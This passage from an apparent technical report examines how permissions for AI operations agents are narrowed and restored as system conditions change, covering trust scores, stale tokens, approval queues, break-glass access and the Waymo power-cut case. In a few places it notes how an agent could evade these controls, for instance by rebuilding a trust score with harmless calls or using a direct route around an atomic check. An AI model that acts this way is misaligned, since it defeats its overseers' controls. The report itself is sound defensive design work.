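| Agent always at the top level | 2.5% |
| No final check that can block a request | 8.4% |

Moving the agent between levels made a small difference, and the researchers do not report whether it was statistically significant. The check on each request mattered much more, which makes sense because a request that fails it goes no further, whatever the agent's level. An operator with limited time should probably build good checks on individual requests first and add levels later.

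The system lowered the agent's level 24 to 61 milliseconds after detecting a problem. The agent returned to the top level 56 to 118 seconds after the disruption ended. Rajankar and colleagues did not test how longer or shorter waiting periods would affect safety, so their results do not show how slow restoration should be.

### Scores that remember bad behavior

AgentCap, an authorization system from Virginia Tech, keeps a trust score for each agent. As Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe it, an agent starts at 0.8. Each anomaly cuts its score by 30 percent, and each normal outcome closes 1 percent of the remaining gap to 1:

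*after an anomaly: new score = 0.7 × old score*

*after a normal outcome: new score = old score + 0.01 × (1 − old score)*

The score determines what the agent may do. In the example bank policy, transferring money requires a score of at least 0.8, and an agent scoring below 0.3 loses all its permissions and goes into a sandbox. With the default settings, an agent loses write permissions after its second anomaly in a row and enters the sandbox after its third.

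Two anomalies take the score from 0.8 to 0.56 and then to 0.392, leaving a gap of 0.608. Each normal outcome multiplies the gap by 0.99. To transfer money again, the agent has to shrink the gap to 0.2:

*0.608 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.2*

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is *n* = 111, so the agent needs 111 normal outcomes to undo two anomalies. After a single anomaly, it would need 79. The second anomaly adds only 32 because recovery is faster when the gap is larger.

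The agent can meet the threshold for other writes sooner. That threshold must be above 0.392 and no higher than 0.56, since the agent loses write permissions at the second anomaly but not the first. Depending on the threshold's exact value, the agent's score reaches it again after 1 to 33 normal outcomes. After a third anomaly, the agent is sandboxed and can't recover through normal outcomes, because the system refuses all its requests. Presumably a person has to release it.

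AgentCap handles slow deterioration better than TRAP because its score reflects past anomalies and its thresholds are absolute. If an agent causes one anomaly after every 20 normal outcomes, its score recovers only partly each time, and the eleventh anomaly takes it just below 0.3. TRAP's drop rule doesn't add up small declines in this way.

The strictness can be a problem too. New agents start exactly at the threshold for transferring money, so a single anomaly blocks transfers for the next 79 outcomes. An agent with a long clean record has some margin above that threshold, but not much, since one anomaly lowers even a perfect score of 1 to 0.7.

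Suresh and Gao tested 23 configurations. Agents entered the sandbox after 1 to 10 anomalies, depending on the configuration, so the settings matter a great deal. The one legitimate request in each trial always went through, but one request per trial is little evidence of how often the score would hinder an honest agent. The paper's main results, which show large reductions in successful attacks, are for the whole system and do not isolate the effect of the trust score.

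### Separating conduct from surroundings

TRAP and AgentCap both mix the agent's behavior with the conditions around it. In AgentCap, an anomaly can be a harmful action or any request that the system refuses. If the web shop added its load rule to such a system, a new agent would lose its write permissions after two refused drains at peak load, even though the only problem with its requests was their timing. An agent that kept retrying after a temporary refusal, as Kubernetes' standard command for emptying a machine does, would be in the sandbox after three attempts.

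TRAP has the opposite problem, because an agent's good conduct can outweigh dangerous conditions. Risk can lower readiness by at most 0.20, so an agent with perfect trust and stability would have a readiness of 0.60 even at maximum risk, which is enough for level 3. If the web shop used TRAP's example levels and counted load as risk, its most trusted agent could still drain servers when load was at its peak.

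Sharma and colleagues try to trace problems to their causes. In their score, a tool loses points if network performance gets worse after the tool makes a change. If one action triggers several related penalties close together, only the largest counts. This avoids the double counting in the web shop's risk score, where one bad release produced all 80 points. But performance can also get worse after a change for unrelated reasons, such as a sudden rise in traffic, and the tool would still lose points.

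It is probably better to keep separate records of system load and of each agent's conduct. If load is too high, the web shop should stop every agent from draining servers, and lift the restriction automatically once load has stayed low for a while. If one agent has misbehaved, the shop should restrict that agent, and should not give its permissions back just because load is low. An agent would need to pass both checks, as in the scheme that combines roles with attribute rules. Separate records would also let an engineer see why an agent had lost a permission, which a combined score hides.

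A system that restores permissions after misconduct also has to decide what counts as evidence. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), Zhang and Zhang propose that the user set a fixed ceiling when first granting authority. The system may reduce an agent's permissions below that ceiling at any time but may expand them only on specified evidence, and nothing the agent does can raise the ceiling. They point out that if the agent can produce the evidence itself, the ceiling is the only firm guarantee. AgentCap's normal outcomes are largely evidence of this kind, since the agent chooses which calls to make and could rebuild its score with harmless ones. Before restoring a permission as consequential as draining servers, the web shop could instead require an engineer's approval or a test that the agent doesn't control.

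## Keeping a permission current until the action takes effect

Withdrawing a permission protects a system only once the enforcement point acts on the withdrawal. Suppose the web shop's decision point approves a drain of server group B at 8:59, when the other two groups have spare capacity. The call then waits in a queue for two minutes while traffic climbs past the limit. If the enforcement point relies on the earlier approval, it will let the drain through even though the conditions for approving it no longer hold.

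A time-of-check to time-of-use problem occurs when the conditions a system checked change before the action takes effect. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes a version in which the authority behind a permission was valid when the system granted it but is gone when the agent acts. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and named authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever" as one of four root causes of the problems covered in those papers. This root cause affects permissions that outlast their task, files that change after an agent reads them, and tools that a user approves once and never examines again.

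A related flaw in Claude Code, a commercial product, let versions before 1.0.111 run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the dialog asking whether to trust it. In the web shop, the check did come before the action, but it was out of date by the time the action happened.

### How long an outdated token lasts

Suppose an agent makes five calls a second and its token, whose contents are fixed, has 15 minutes left when conditions change. Before the token expires, the agent can make

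*5 calls per second × 60 seconds × 15 minutes = 4,500 more calls*

Most of those calls might be harmless, such as reading metrics, but an enforcement point that checks only the token would accept all 4,500, including any drains.

Shortening a token's lifetime reduces the exposure proportionally. A one-minute token would let the agent make at most 300 more calls, but the agent would need 1,440 new tokens a day. Renewal helps only if the server checks system state before issuing each token, because a server that checks only identity would renew the outdated permission.

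*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft standard from July 2026, defines a short-lived token as one that lasts at most 60 minutes. The definition covers tokens for services that receive security messages, not tokens for agents. An agent with an hour left on its token could make 18,000 more calls at the same rate.

A permission can also last for a piece of work instead of a fixed time. PORTICO, one of the systems in Rashidi's survey, gives an agent a permission for one subtask and revokes it as soon as the subtask ends. This would stop the web shop's agent from using a drain permission left over from last night's patching, but it would not help if traffic doubled halfway through the job.

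### Telling other services about a change

One service can notify another of a change before a token expires. For example, a service that manages company laptops could report that one of them no longer meets security rules, and an email service could respond by ending the session on that laptop. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online login, approved final specifications for these messages. The Shared Signals Framework governs how the messages travel, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what they can report. Companies had worked on the specifications for more than six years, according to Tulshibagwale (2025) in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*.

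*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers "human or robotic users", so an agent can be the subject of a message. It defines eight types of event, which report that a session has started, appeared or been revoked, or that a token's contents, a credential, the strength of a login, a device's compliance or a risk level has changed. None of them reports high load, an open incident or a change freeze.

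The web shop could adapt the event that signals a change in a token's contents. One of the specification's sample messages changes the value "trusted network" to false because a user has left a trusted network. The shop could put a value such as "drains allowed" in its agents' tokens and send a similar message when load rises. Every service that receives the message would have to know what "drains allowed" means.

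Using an event that other products already support would be easier, but there are few to choose from. The interoperability profile covers only revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in device compliance, and a product can conform by supporting just one of these. Revoking the agent's session would stop it from draining servers, but it would probably also stop it from reading the metrics it needs to investigate.

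Messages take time too. Under the profile, a sender can push each message to the receiver, or the receiver can poll, meaning that it asks for new messages at intervals. If the receiver doesn't choose, the method is polling. The profile sets neither a polling interval nor a maximum delay. In several of CAEP's sample messages, the sender issues the message 168 seconds after the event it reports. Those times are only illustrative, but a real delay of that length would matter, as this comparison shows for an agent making five calls a second:

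| How the enforcement point learns of the change | Delay | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| Token expires after an hour | 60 minutes | 18,000 |
| Token expires after 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 4,500 |
| Message goes out as late as in CAEP's samples | 168 seconds | 840 |
| Receiver polls every 30 seconds | Up to 30 seconds | 150 |

A lost message is more dangerous than a late one, because a receiver that gets no message normally continues as if nothing has changed. The profile lets receivers request a test message to check that the connection works. Short token lifetimes are still sensible, because an outdated permission then expires even if the message never arrives.

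### A fresh check on every call

The remaining option is to query the decision point again before each action. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, recommends this for a problem it calls workflow authorization drift. The problem is an example in OWASP's first top-ten list for agentic applications, which it released in December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025).

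*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a procurement agent that gets authorization for a purchase workflow. Somebody then lowers the user's spending limit, but the agent completes the purchase with the token it received earlier. Suppose the limit was $10,000 at the start and is $2,000 when the agent places an $8,000 order. A system that authorized the whole workflow once would accept the order, while one that checked the limit before each action would refuse it.

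OWASP also recommends permissions that cover a single task and expire. Expiry would restrict how long the agent could keep buying under the old limit, but it alone would not have stopped this purchase if the agent had placed the order before the token expired.

Checking every call adds load to the decision point and its data sources. Two agents making five calls a second each would use up the ten queries a second that AWS's change calendar allows. Reusing recent answers reduces the number of queries, but a call could then be allowed for a short time after the state has changed.

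A fresh check can also rest on an old reading. The number of calls that get through after a change depends on every delay along the way:

*further calls = calls per second × (time to detect the change + time to pass it on + time until the action takes effect)*

Suppose the shop needs 300 seconds to detect a problem, as in Google's burn-rate example, 30 seconds to send messages about it and 2 seconds to complete a call. At five calls a second, the agent can make 1,660 calls after the problem starts. Replacing the messages with a check on every call would prevent only 150 of them. An operator should therefore find out which delay is longest before trying to shorten any of them.

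### Gaps between an agent's own steps

Even without a token or queue, an agent can create a gap by reading something in one tool call and acting on it in the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, published the first study of this problem in language-model agents. They took an existing set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, and removed those that involved a single call or a planted attack. They judged by hand that 56 of the remaining 66 tasks were vulnerable, because a later call depended on something the agent had read earlier still being true.

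They tried three defenses on an agent running GPT-4o:

- Before the agent made a plan, a language model rewrote the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong think the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools.
- A monitor watched for risky pairs of tool calls and could stop the second one. GPT-4o had chosen the pairs from the tools' descriptions. The monitor caught 25 percent of vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14 percent of those the agent actually planned.
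- The researchers combined risky pairs into single tools. In the Slack tasks, this reduced the average time between the two steps from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 percent to 8 percent. If each task ran once, that is a small drop, from about eight runs to five. The 12 percent may also be far too low, since 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the researchers counted only the runs that their monitor flagged. The monitor would catch about eight of the 55, and eight is 12 percent of 66.

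The combined tools are the most promising of the three. With all the defenses running, the gap shrank from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, because the model no longer had to read the first result and decide what to do next. The web shop could replace its separate "read load" and "drain" tools with one that drains a group only if the others would stay below 70 percent. The system could still change in the remaining fraction of a second, but that is much less likely than during a long chain of reasoning.

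Rashidi describes a follow-up study of ten open-source browser agents, which found the same problem. A web page could change after an agent planned a click but before it clicked. The longest delays between planning and acting come from waiting for a person to approve the action.

### Approvals that wait for a person

Asking a person to approve risky actions is a common safeguard, but the wait lengthens the gap between the check and the action. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) illustrates this with a team budget. The team has spent 9 credits when two agents each ask to spend more. Either request alone would fit within the budget, but both are checked against the same total of 9, so both succeed and spending reaches 11. The web shop faced the same problem when two agents asked to drain different groups at once.

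In a slower version, the first agent's request goes to a person for review, and the second agent spends the credit in the meantime. If the system acts on the approval without rechecking the budget, the team overspends. Peng and Wu's system rechecks the budget when the reviewer answers and refuses the first request. A system could instead reserve the credit during the review. For a drain, a reservation would avoid wasting the reviewer's time, but no other agent could drain a group until the reviewer responded.

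Some agent software doesn't recheck permission before it acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the approval step in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. LangChain shows the reviewer the system's state at the time of the agent's request, accepts the approval later and then carries out the action without another check. In the test, it applied all 14 writes, including eight that were no longer authorized. The agent couldn't have caught the problem, because the model isn't called between the change in authority and the action.

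Santos-Grueiro then added one check before the tool ran and another at the final resource. In this small test, the first check refused six attempts, and the second refused three that the first had allowed, including one where an approver had withdrawn consent after the first check. Writes with a current approval still went through, including one where a second approver had stepped in after the first approver withdrew.

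The final check also has to confirm that the state the approval was based on hasn't changed. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a run in which one agent session read a protected file and queued a change to it for approval. While the request waited, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer version of the file. When the system released the first session's change, it rechecked the requester, the file, the type of operation, and whether the permission was still current. These checks passed, so the system overwrote the newer version, even though the first session's approval was based on the older one.

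This was a single run built to show that the failure is possible, so it doesn't measure how often the failure happens. The remedy is to record which version of the file the agent read, then compare it with the current version and write the change in one atomic operation, so that no other change can come between the comparison and the write.

### When evidence stops applying

These remedies only work if the system can identify the current permission. Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), published in November 2026, calculates that permission and rejects actions approved under an earlier one. Under ACCA, evidence that an agent is safe to use can stop applying even if nobody has shown it to be wrong.

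Suppose a firm tests a trading agent in calm markets and finds that it trades reliably. If the market then crashes, the test results are still genuine and haven't expired, but they provide little information about how the agent will trade in a crash. In Shajari's terms, the evidence remains valid but is no longer applicable. The same can happen when a dependency changes, such as when a data source that the tests assumed was reliable begins to fail. Replacing the agent's model can also make earlier tests inapplicable.

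ACCA counts a piece of evidence only if

*the evidence is valid, and current conditions match the assumptions behind it*

The remaining evidence supports claims such as "this strategy is safe for autonomous trading". A policy then turns the supported claims and current conditions into permissions. These permissions can never exceed the user's fixed ceiling, as in Zhang and Zhang's proposal. Shajari presents the link from evidence to permission as the new part of the work.

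A test might have shown that the web shop's operations agent drains servers safely when all three groups are healthy. If group C failed, that result would no longer apply, and the shop's policy might require an engineer to approve drains, even though the agent's program and credentials were the same.

ACCA recalculates an agent's permissions when a relevant condition changes. If the agent has lost or regained permissions, ACCA raises a version number by one. If the permissions haven't changed, it leaves the number alone, because otherwise a system whose readings change every second would make every queued action outdated almost immediately.

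### From version 41 to version 42

Shajari illustrates the mechanism with an order waiting in a queue:

1. The trading agent asks to place an order. The order is within its current limit, so the system approves it and attaches version number 41.
2. The order goes into a queue, to be submitted later by a separate program.
3. New evidence shows that conditions have changed. The system recalculates the agent's permissions, lowers its trading limit and moves to version 42.
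4. The order reaches the front of the queue. The enforcement point compares its version number, 41, with the current one, 42, and rejects it.
5. If policy allows, the agent can ask again. The system then decides the request from the beginning under version 42.

Nobody edited the policy or revoked the agent's credential, so a program that checked only for those changes could have submitted the order. The enforcement point's comparison is also simple, because it doesn't depend on why the permissions changed.

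That simplicity means the system can reject harmless actions. One version number covers all of an agent's permissions, so lowering the limit on drains would also invalidate a queued request to add capacity. An action can fail even after conditions return to normal. If the trading limit recovered before the order reached the front of the queue, the system would be at version 43 and would still reject an order from version 41. Permissions that change often would make this worse, since each change invalidates every queued action. Shajari suggests separate version numbers for different tasks or resources as a possible extension.

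A version number for the agent's overall permissions can also miss a change to a single approval. Suppose the agent may place orders up to $10,000, and an $8,000 order has the compliance approval it needs. If the compliance officer withdraws that approval, the agent's $10,000 limit stays the same, and so does the version number. ACCA's design includes an optional second number for such cases, but the prototype does not implement it.

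### What the trading prototype tested

Shajari built the prototype on an open-source project called AI Hedge Fund and connected it to a simulated broker. The main test of changing conditions kept the agent, its credentials and the evidence the same, and changed only the market:

| Market | Does the evidence apply? | What the agent could do | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Place live orders up to $10,000 | 1 |
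| Unfamiliar | No | Propose practice orders up to $1,000 for a person to approve | 2 |
| Normal again | Yes | Regain its earlier permissions | 3 |

The user's ceiling was $30,000 throughout. Another test applied two policies to the same evidence and market change. The cautious policy produced the restrictions in the middle row, while the more tolerant one let the agent keep placing live orders up to $5,000. ACCA's calculation therefore depends heavily on a policy that someone has to write, and neither result shows which limit would have been safe.

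Shajari also tested changes that should have no effect. Switching a dashboard's color theme did not change the version number or the agent's permissions. The prototype allowed an order for an approved stock and refused an options order and a type of trade that the user had never authorized.

The test of outdated approvals was simpler than the example of versions 41 and 42, because no order waited in a queue and the broker did not check the version. The system approved an action under version 1. A change then reduced the agent's permissions and moved the system to version 2. When the test presented the old approval directly to a local gateway, the gateway rejected it, and the simulated broker received no calls.

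Comparing two version numbers took about 0.08 microseconds, and recalculating permissions took about 3.6. These times come from a preliminary security-operations setup rather than the trading one, and they exclude network traffic, databases and gathering evidence. They suggest that the calculation itself takes little time. A real system would spend far longer detecting changes and passing them on.

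These tests show that the prototype follows its own rules. Shajari designed both the system and the scenarios, has applied for patents on related methods, and did not compare ACCA with a well-built system that rechecks permissions when events occur. The tests supplied each change directly to the prototype, so they do not measure how quickly it would detect one. Until the prototype detects a change, the version number stays the same and the old approvals continue to work. The same happens if nobody has recorded that a piece of evidence depends on the condition that changed.

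### The last step before the effect

The prototype did not test atomic commitment at the final resource, which would close the gap completely. A gateway can find that an order's version number is current and send the order to a broker. If the agent's permissions change a moment later, the broker may accept the order anyway, because it knows nothing about the firm's version numbers. Shajari describes several arrangements that offer different degrees of protection, including these:

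| Where the system checks the version | Protection against an outdated action |
|---|---|
| When the request first arrives | None if the action then waits |
| Immediately before the call to an outside service | A short gap remains |
| At the outside service, which refuses old versions | Lasts until the service accepts the action, if the service enforces the rule correctly |
| In the same atomic operation as the change itself | No outdated change can take effect |

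The stronger arrangements need cooperation from whoever runs the final resource. A company can often arrange this for its own database but may have little influence over a bank or broker. Once an outside service has irrevocably accepted an action, withdrawing the permission cannot stop it. The company can only try to reverse the action or compensate for it, so it should set stricter limits on such actions from the start.

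The web shop could come closer because it controls its own servers. It could keep the number of groups in service, the freeze flag, the list of open incidents and the agent's version number in one database. An atomic operation could then check all four and mark group B as out of service, so no other agent could take out group C in between. Every route to the servers would have to go through that operation, since an agent that found a direct route could bypass it, as direct deletion bypasses Kubernetes' disruption budget.

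But no atomic operation can keep customers' traffic steady while a group drains, so load can rise even after a perfectly timed check. To handle this, the shop has to rely on spare capacity, which is one reason to set its limit at 70 percent rather than 100, and on repeating the check during the drain, as usage control allows.

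## When withdrawing permission makes an emergency worse

An operations agent can be most useful during an incident, which is also when state-conditioned rules are most likely to take away its permissions. In the worst case, a rule blocks the repair that would have lifted the restriction.

Suppose the web shop's three groups each run at 50 percent of capacity when a faulty release reaches group B, which starts failing half its requests. B serves a third of the customers, so one order in six fails. Draining B would send its customers to groups A and C, which still run the old release and would rise to 75 percent. They could handle that, but the shop's drain rule blocks this because 75 percent is over its 70 percent limit and because an incident is open. The incident will stay open until somebody fixes the fault, so the agent has to wait for a person while orders keep failing.

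### Narrower for some actions, wider for others

An agent's permissions should not all be reduced during an incident, because only some actions become riskier. A new release adds another change to a failing system and makes the cause harder to find, and a deletion can destroy data or logs that engineers need for the recovery. But undoing the latest release, or moving traffic away from a failing group, becomes more valuable, and waiting for approval does more harm. Google's gate already works partly this way, since it lets an agent make a repair only when an incident is open.

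The web shop could choose a separate answer for each action and condition. The percentages here are the load on the remaining groups after the action:

| Action | Normal operation | Peak load | Open incident | Lost telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and metrics | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Add capacity | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow up to a fixed amount |
| Roll back the latest release | Ask | Ask | Allow on the failing service | Ask |
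| Move traffic off a failing group | Allow below 70% | Ask | Allow below 90% | Ask |
| Drain a healthy group to patch it | Allow below 70% | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Publish a new release | Ask | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Delete data | Ask | Deny | Deny | Deny |

Normally, a person approves each rollback, but during an incident the agent can roll back the failing service without approval. The agent's role always includes rollbacks and only the approval step changes, so an auditor can still see from the role everything the agent could ever do.

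Peak load and an open incident often coincide, and the two columns then have conflicting rules for moving traffic. Applying the stricter rule could bring the original problem back. The shop could instead use the incident column for repairs to the failing service, because that column still limits traffic to what the servers can carry. The agent could then drain B, raising A and C to 75 percent. If each group were running at 80 percent, the agent still couldn't drain B, because that would push A and C to 120 percent.

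The table will sometimes be wrong. If there is no earlier version without the fault to return to, the only repair may be a new release, which the table forbids during an incident.

### Break-glass access

Break-glass access lets someone override the usual rules in an emergency and account for it afterward. The name comes from fire alarms with a glass cover that a person has to break, as Brucker and Petritsch explain in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (2009). In the traditional version, an administrator creates powerful emergency accounts in advance and keeps the passwords within quick reach, for example in a sealed envelope. The organization monitors the accounts and has a procedure for cleaning up after each use.

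Brucker and Petritsch object that these accounts take work to manage and can be lost or stolen. They build the override into the access policy instead. Their system has a regular policy and one or more emergency levels, each of which allows everything the regular policy does and more. A level has no effect until an authorized person activates it. The decision point tries the regular policy first and then the active levels, starting with those closest to the regular policy. If only an emergency level allows the request, the system can attach duties to the approval, such as detailed logging, and denies the request if it can't carry them out. In their example, only patients can change their own medical records, but a low emergency level lets any user read any record, for instance to check a patient's medication.

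The system can also ask the user to confirm an override. It explains what the user normally may not do, why not and what could go wrong, and the user then accepts responsibility for any misuse. Confirmation is a poor safeguard when the user is an AI agent, which might confirm as readily as it makes any other call and does not risk being fired for misuse. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for a component that carries out agents' changes, keeps break-glass credentials away from agents. The broker denies agents' requests when something it depends on fails, such as the service that tracks revoked permissions. A certified human operator can then sign an override. The broker verifies the signature and checks a separate emergency policy. Every override raises an alert and leaves a permanent record.

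Brucker and Petritsch assume that an emergency extends people's rights, which they consider essential in health care and disaster management. For applications that need the opposite, they suggest emergency policies that can only deny. They treat these as separate cases, but an operations incident needs both at once:

*allow if (the regular policy or an active emergency level allows it) and no active emergency policy denies it*

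For the web shop, an emergency level could let the agent roll back a release without approval, while an emergency denial stopped new releases.

### Criticality-aware access control

Break-glass access usually depends on a person declaring an emergency. Criticality-aware access control instead changes permissions automatically when a system detects a critical event. Gupta and Mukherjee proposed it with Krishna Venkatasubramanian in 2006 for smart spaces, which are places fitted with sensors and networked devices. They added a value called criticality to a model in which roles depend on context. Criticality measures how urgently someone has to deal with the effects of the event.

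The web shop could measure criticality as the time left before serious harm. A memory leak that will exhaust a server in six hours leaves plenty of time to wake an engineer, but a fault that fails every order does not. The rule for extra permissions could then be

*act without approval if time until serious harm < time needed to get an answer*

Gupta and Mukherjee list five requirements for handling critical events: responsiveness, correctness, non-interference, liveness and non-repudiability. In the web shop, these could mean that the agent gets its extra permissions in time and gets only those the incident calls for. If two incidents happen at once, changes made for one shouldn't undo those made for the other. The emergency permissions should eventually end, and nobody who used them should be able to deny it later.

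### Limiting the abuse of emergency access

Emergency access gives anyone who wants more power a reason to fake an emergency. *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) gives the example of a building that unlocks its doors for firefighters but would also unlock them for an attacker who triggered the alarm.

Emergency accounts with permanent powers attract attackers even without a false alarm. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) attributes a breach at Microsoft to an attacker who used an account with this kind of elevated access. It proposes accounts that have no powers of their own and can only request temporary ones. Several people must approve each request, and activating the account immediately alerts the security team. The approvals make abuse harder but take time, and a small company may struggle to find two approvers at 3 a.m.

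A narrow grant limits the damage without adding a delay. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) applies this to health records when a patient's explicit consent is unavailable. The system requires verified evidence of an emergency and releases only the smallest relevant set of records. The web shop could require evidence that the agent doesn't control, such as the error rate customers experience, and then widen permissions only for the failing service.

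The extra permissions also need an expiry time. The shop could end them when the incident closes, but an incident record can stay open long after the fault is gone. Adding a time limit of, say, 30 minutes would cover that case, and an engineer could renew the permissions if the repair took longer.

Expiry doesn't limit what an agent does in the first 30 minutes. A later audit may deter a person from misusing emergency access, but with an agent it mainly helps people find and undo mistakes. The audit can also show that the regular policy is too strict. Brucker and Petritsch want organizations to write regular policies that keep overrides rare, so one that logs an override every night should probably change its policy.

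### Asking a person, and the Waymo power cut

Requiring a person's approval works well when requests are few and unrelated. But in an emergency, a single fault can cause many machines to request approval at once.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut also caused a sharp spike in confirmation requests, and delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

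Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages, but they didn't suit the fleet it had by December.

More figures came out at a city hearing in March 2026. Data that Waymo submitted to a state regulator recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) says these stops lasted two minutes or more. KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars. They seem to have confused stops with cars, because a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 robotaxis entered the outage zone.

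At the time of the hearing, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for a national fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. If it had the same number in December, and all 70 had been available, each would have had more than 11 cars to look after in the outage zone.

The delays also affected emergency services. A city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the substation fire. A safeguard meant for unusual conditions therefore hindered the response to the fire that had caused those conditions.

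Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo has since updated its whole fleet with information about power outages, so that cars can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also revised its emergency procedures, improved its ability to add staff during major incidents and set up a triage system for operational problems. At the hearing, its representatives would not say how many people it had added.

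The Waymo case is only a parallel to state-conditioned permission, because no gate had withdrawn the cars' permission to cross. But Waymo's software update resembles the incident column of the web shop's table, because it uses information about an emergency to let machines do more without requesting confirmation.

### How an approval queue grows

A queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than people can answer them. If *a* requests arrive each hour and reviewers can answer *c*, then after *t* hours

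*requests waiting = (a − c) × t*

*delay for the last request = requests waiting / c*

Suppose a fault causes the web shop's agents to make 200 approval requests an hour and the engineers on duty can answer 60. After half an hour, 100 requests have arrived and the engineers have answered 30. At one answer a minute, the last of the remaining 70 will wait another 70 minutes. By then, conditions may have changed so much that the system has to check the request again before acting on the approval.

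Delays build up quickly. After two minutes, about seven requests have arrived and the engineers have answered two, so a new request waits about five minutes.

To keep up, the shop would need more than three times as many reviewers, ready before the incident began. Reducing the number of requests is usually cheaper. If 150 of the 200 requests are for easily reversible actions that the agent may take alone, the engineers can handle the other 50. An engineer could also settle many requests with one decision, such as approving the rollback of a bad release on every affected service. Engineers should review the requests that still need individual attention in order of how much harm a delay would do, rather than in order of arrival.

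People may also approve requests just to make them stop. Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense*, describe the 2022 breach at Uber, where an attacker with a contractor's stolen password kept triggering login approval requests until the contractor accepted one.

### Failing closed or failing open

The system also needs a default for when a signal is missing or no reviewer answers in time. It can deny the request (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). *Sovereign Execution Broker* fails closed for agents, which is the natural choice when the main worry is an intruder.

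Povey (1999) argued in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. Peisert and Bishop (2010) similarly write in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* that too much access makes breaches more likely, while too little amounts to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs.

An operator can compare the two errors by their cost, much as risk-adaptable access control does. Let *p* be the chance that the action would do harm, *H* the cost of that harm, and *D* the cost of refusing an action that would have been harmless. Allowing the action is cheaper on average if

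*p × H < (1 − p) × D*, which is the same as *p < D / (H + D)*

The web shop might make these estimates for requests that arrive when it has no load readings:

| Action | Cost if wrongly allowed | Cost if wrongly refused | Allow if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back a release that is failing orders | $500 | $5,000 | 91% |
| Drain a group for an urgent security patch | $50,000 | $5,000 | 9% |
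| Drain a group for a routine patch | $50,000 | $100 | 0.2% |
| Delete old data | $1,000,000 | $100 | 0.01% |

The shop should fail closed for deletions and routine drains even if harm is unlikely. It should fail open for the rollback unless harm is almost certain. The urgent drain is harder to decide, partly because readings often disappear when a system is already failing, so harm is more likely than usual when they are missing.

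A mistaken rollback does little harm because the agent can reinstall the newer release. Povey's "optimistic" system for Unix takes advantage of this kind of reversibility. Brucker and Petritsch summarize the optimistic approach as checking access after the event, with secure auditing and a way to undo whatever the user should not have done.

Reversibility justifies failing open only if waiting would cause harm and somebody can undo the action in time. Without telemetry, neither the agent nor an engineer may notice that a rollback has made things worse. The agent also has to keep its permission to reverse the rollback, which a rule against new releases might take away. Some rollbacks are also hard to reverse, for example if the newer release has already changed how the database stores orders.

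In the web shop's table, the agent has to ask before rolling back a release when telemetry is missing. The shop could let the agent roll back each failing service once if nobody answers within five minutes, then require it to wait until telemetry returns or an engineer replies. The limit keeps a series of individually reversible actions from adding up to a serious outage. It also restricts what an attacker could gain by cutting off telemetry.

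### Weighing risk against lost functions

Another way to avoid blocking essential work is to remove the least essential permissions first. Alnour and colleagues propose a method for doing this, but it is for people logging in to hospital and industrial systems rather than for AI agents.

In one scenario, a physician in an ambulance logs in over unsecured Wi-Fi using only a smartcard, because extra login steps would delay care. An attacker could take over the session. The method accepts the weak login and limits what the session can do. It starts from the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the login:

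*residual risk = likelihood of a successful attack × impact*

The impact depends on which records the session can reach, how sensitive they are and the strongest right the session has over each. The right to read a record counts as 0.25, to add to it 0.5, to change it 0.75 and to delete it 1. If a user could delete a diagnosis and can now only read it, the diagnosis contributes three-quarters less to the impact.

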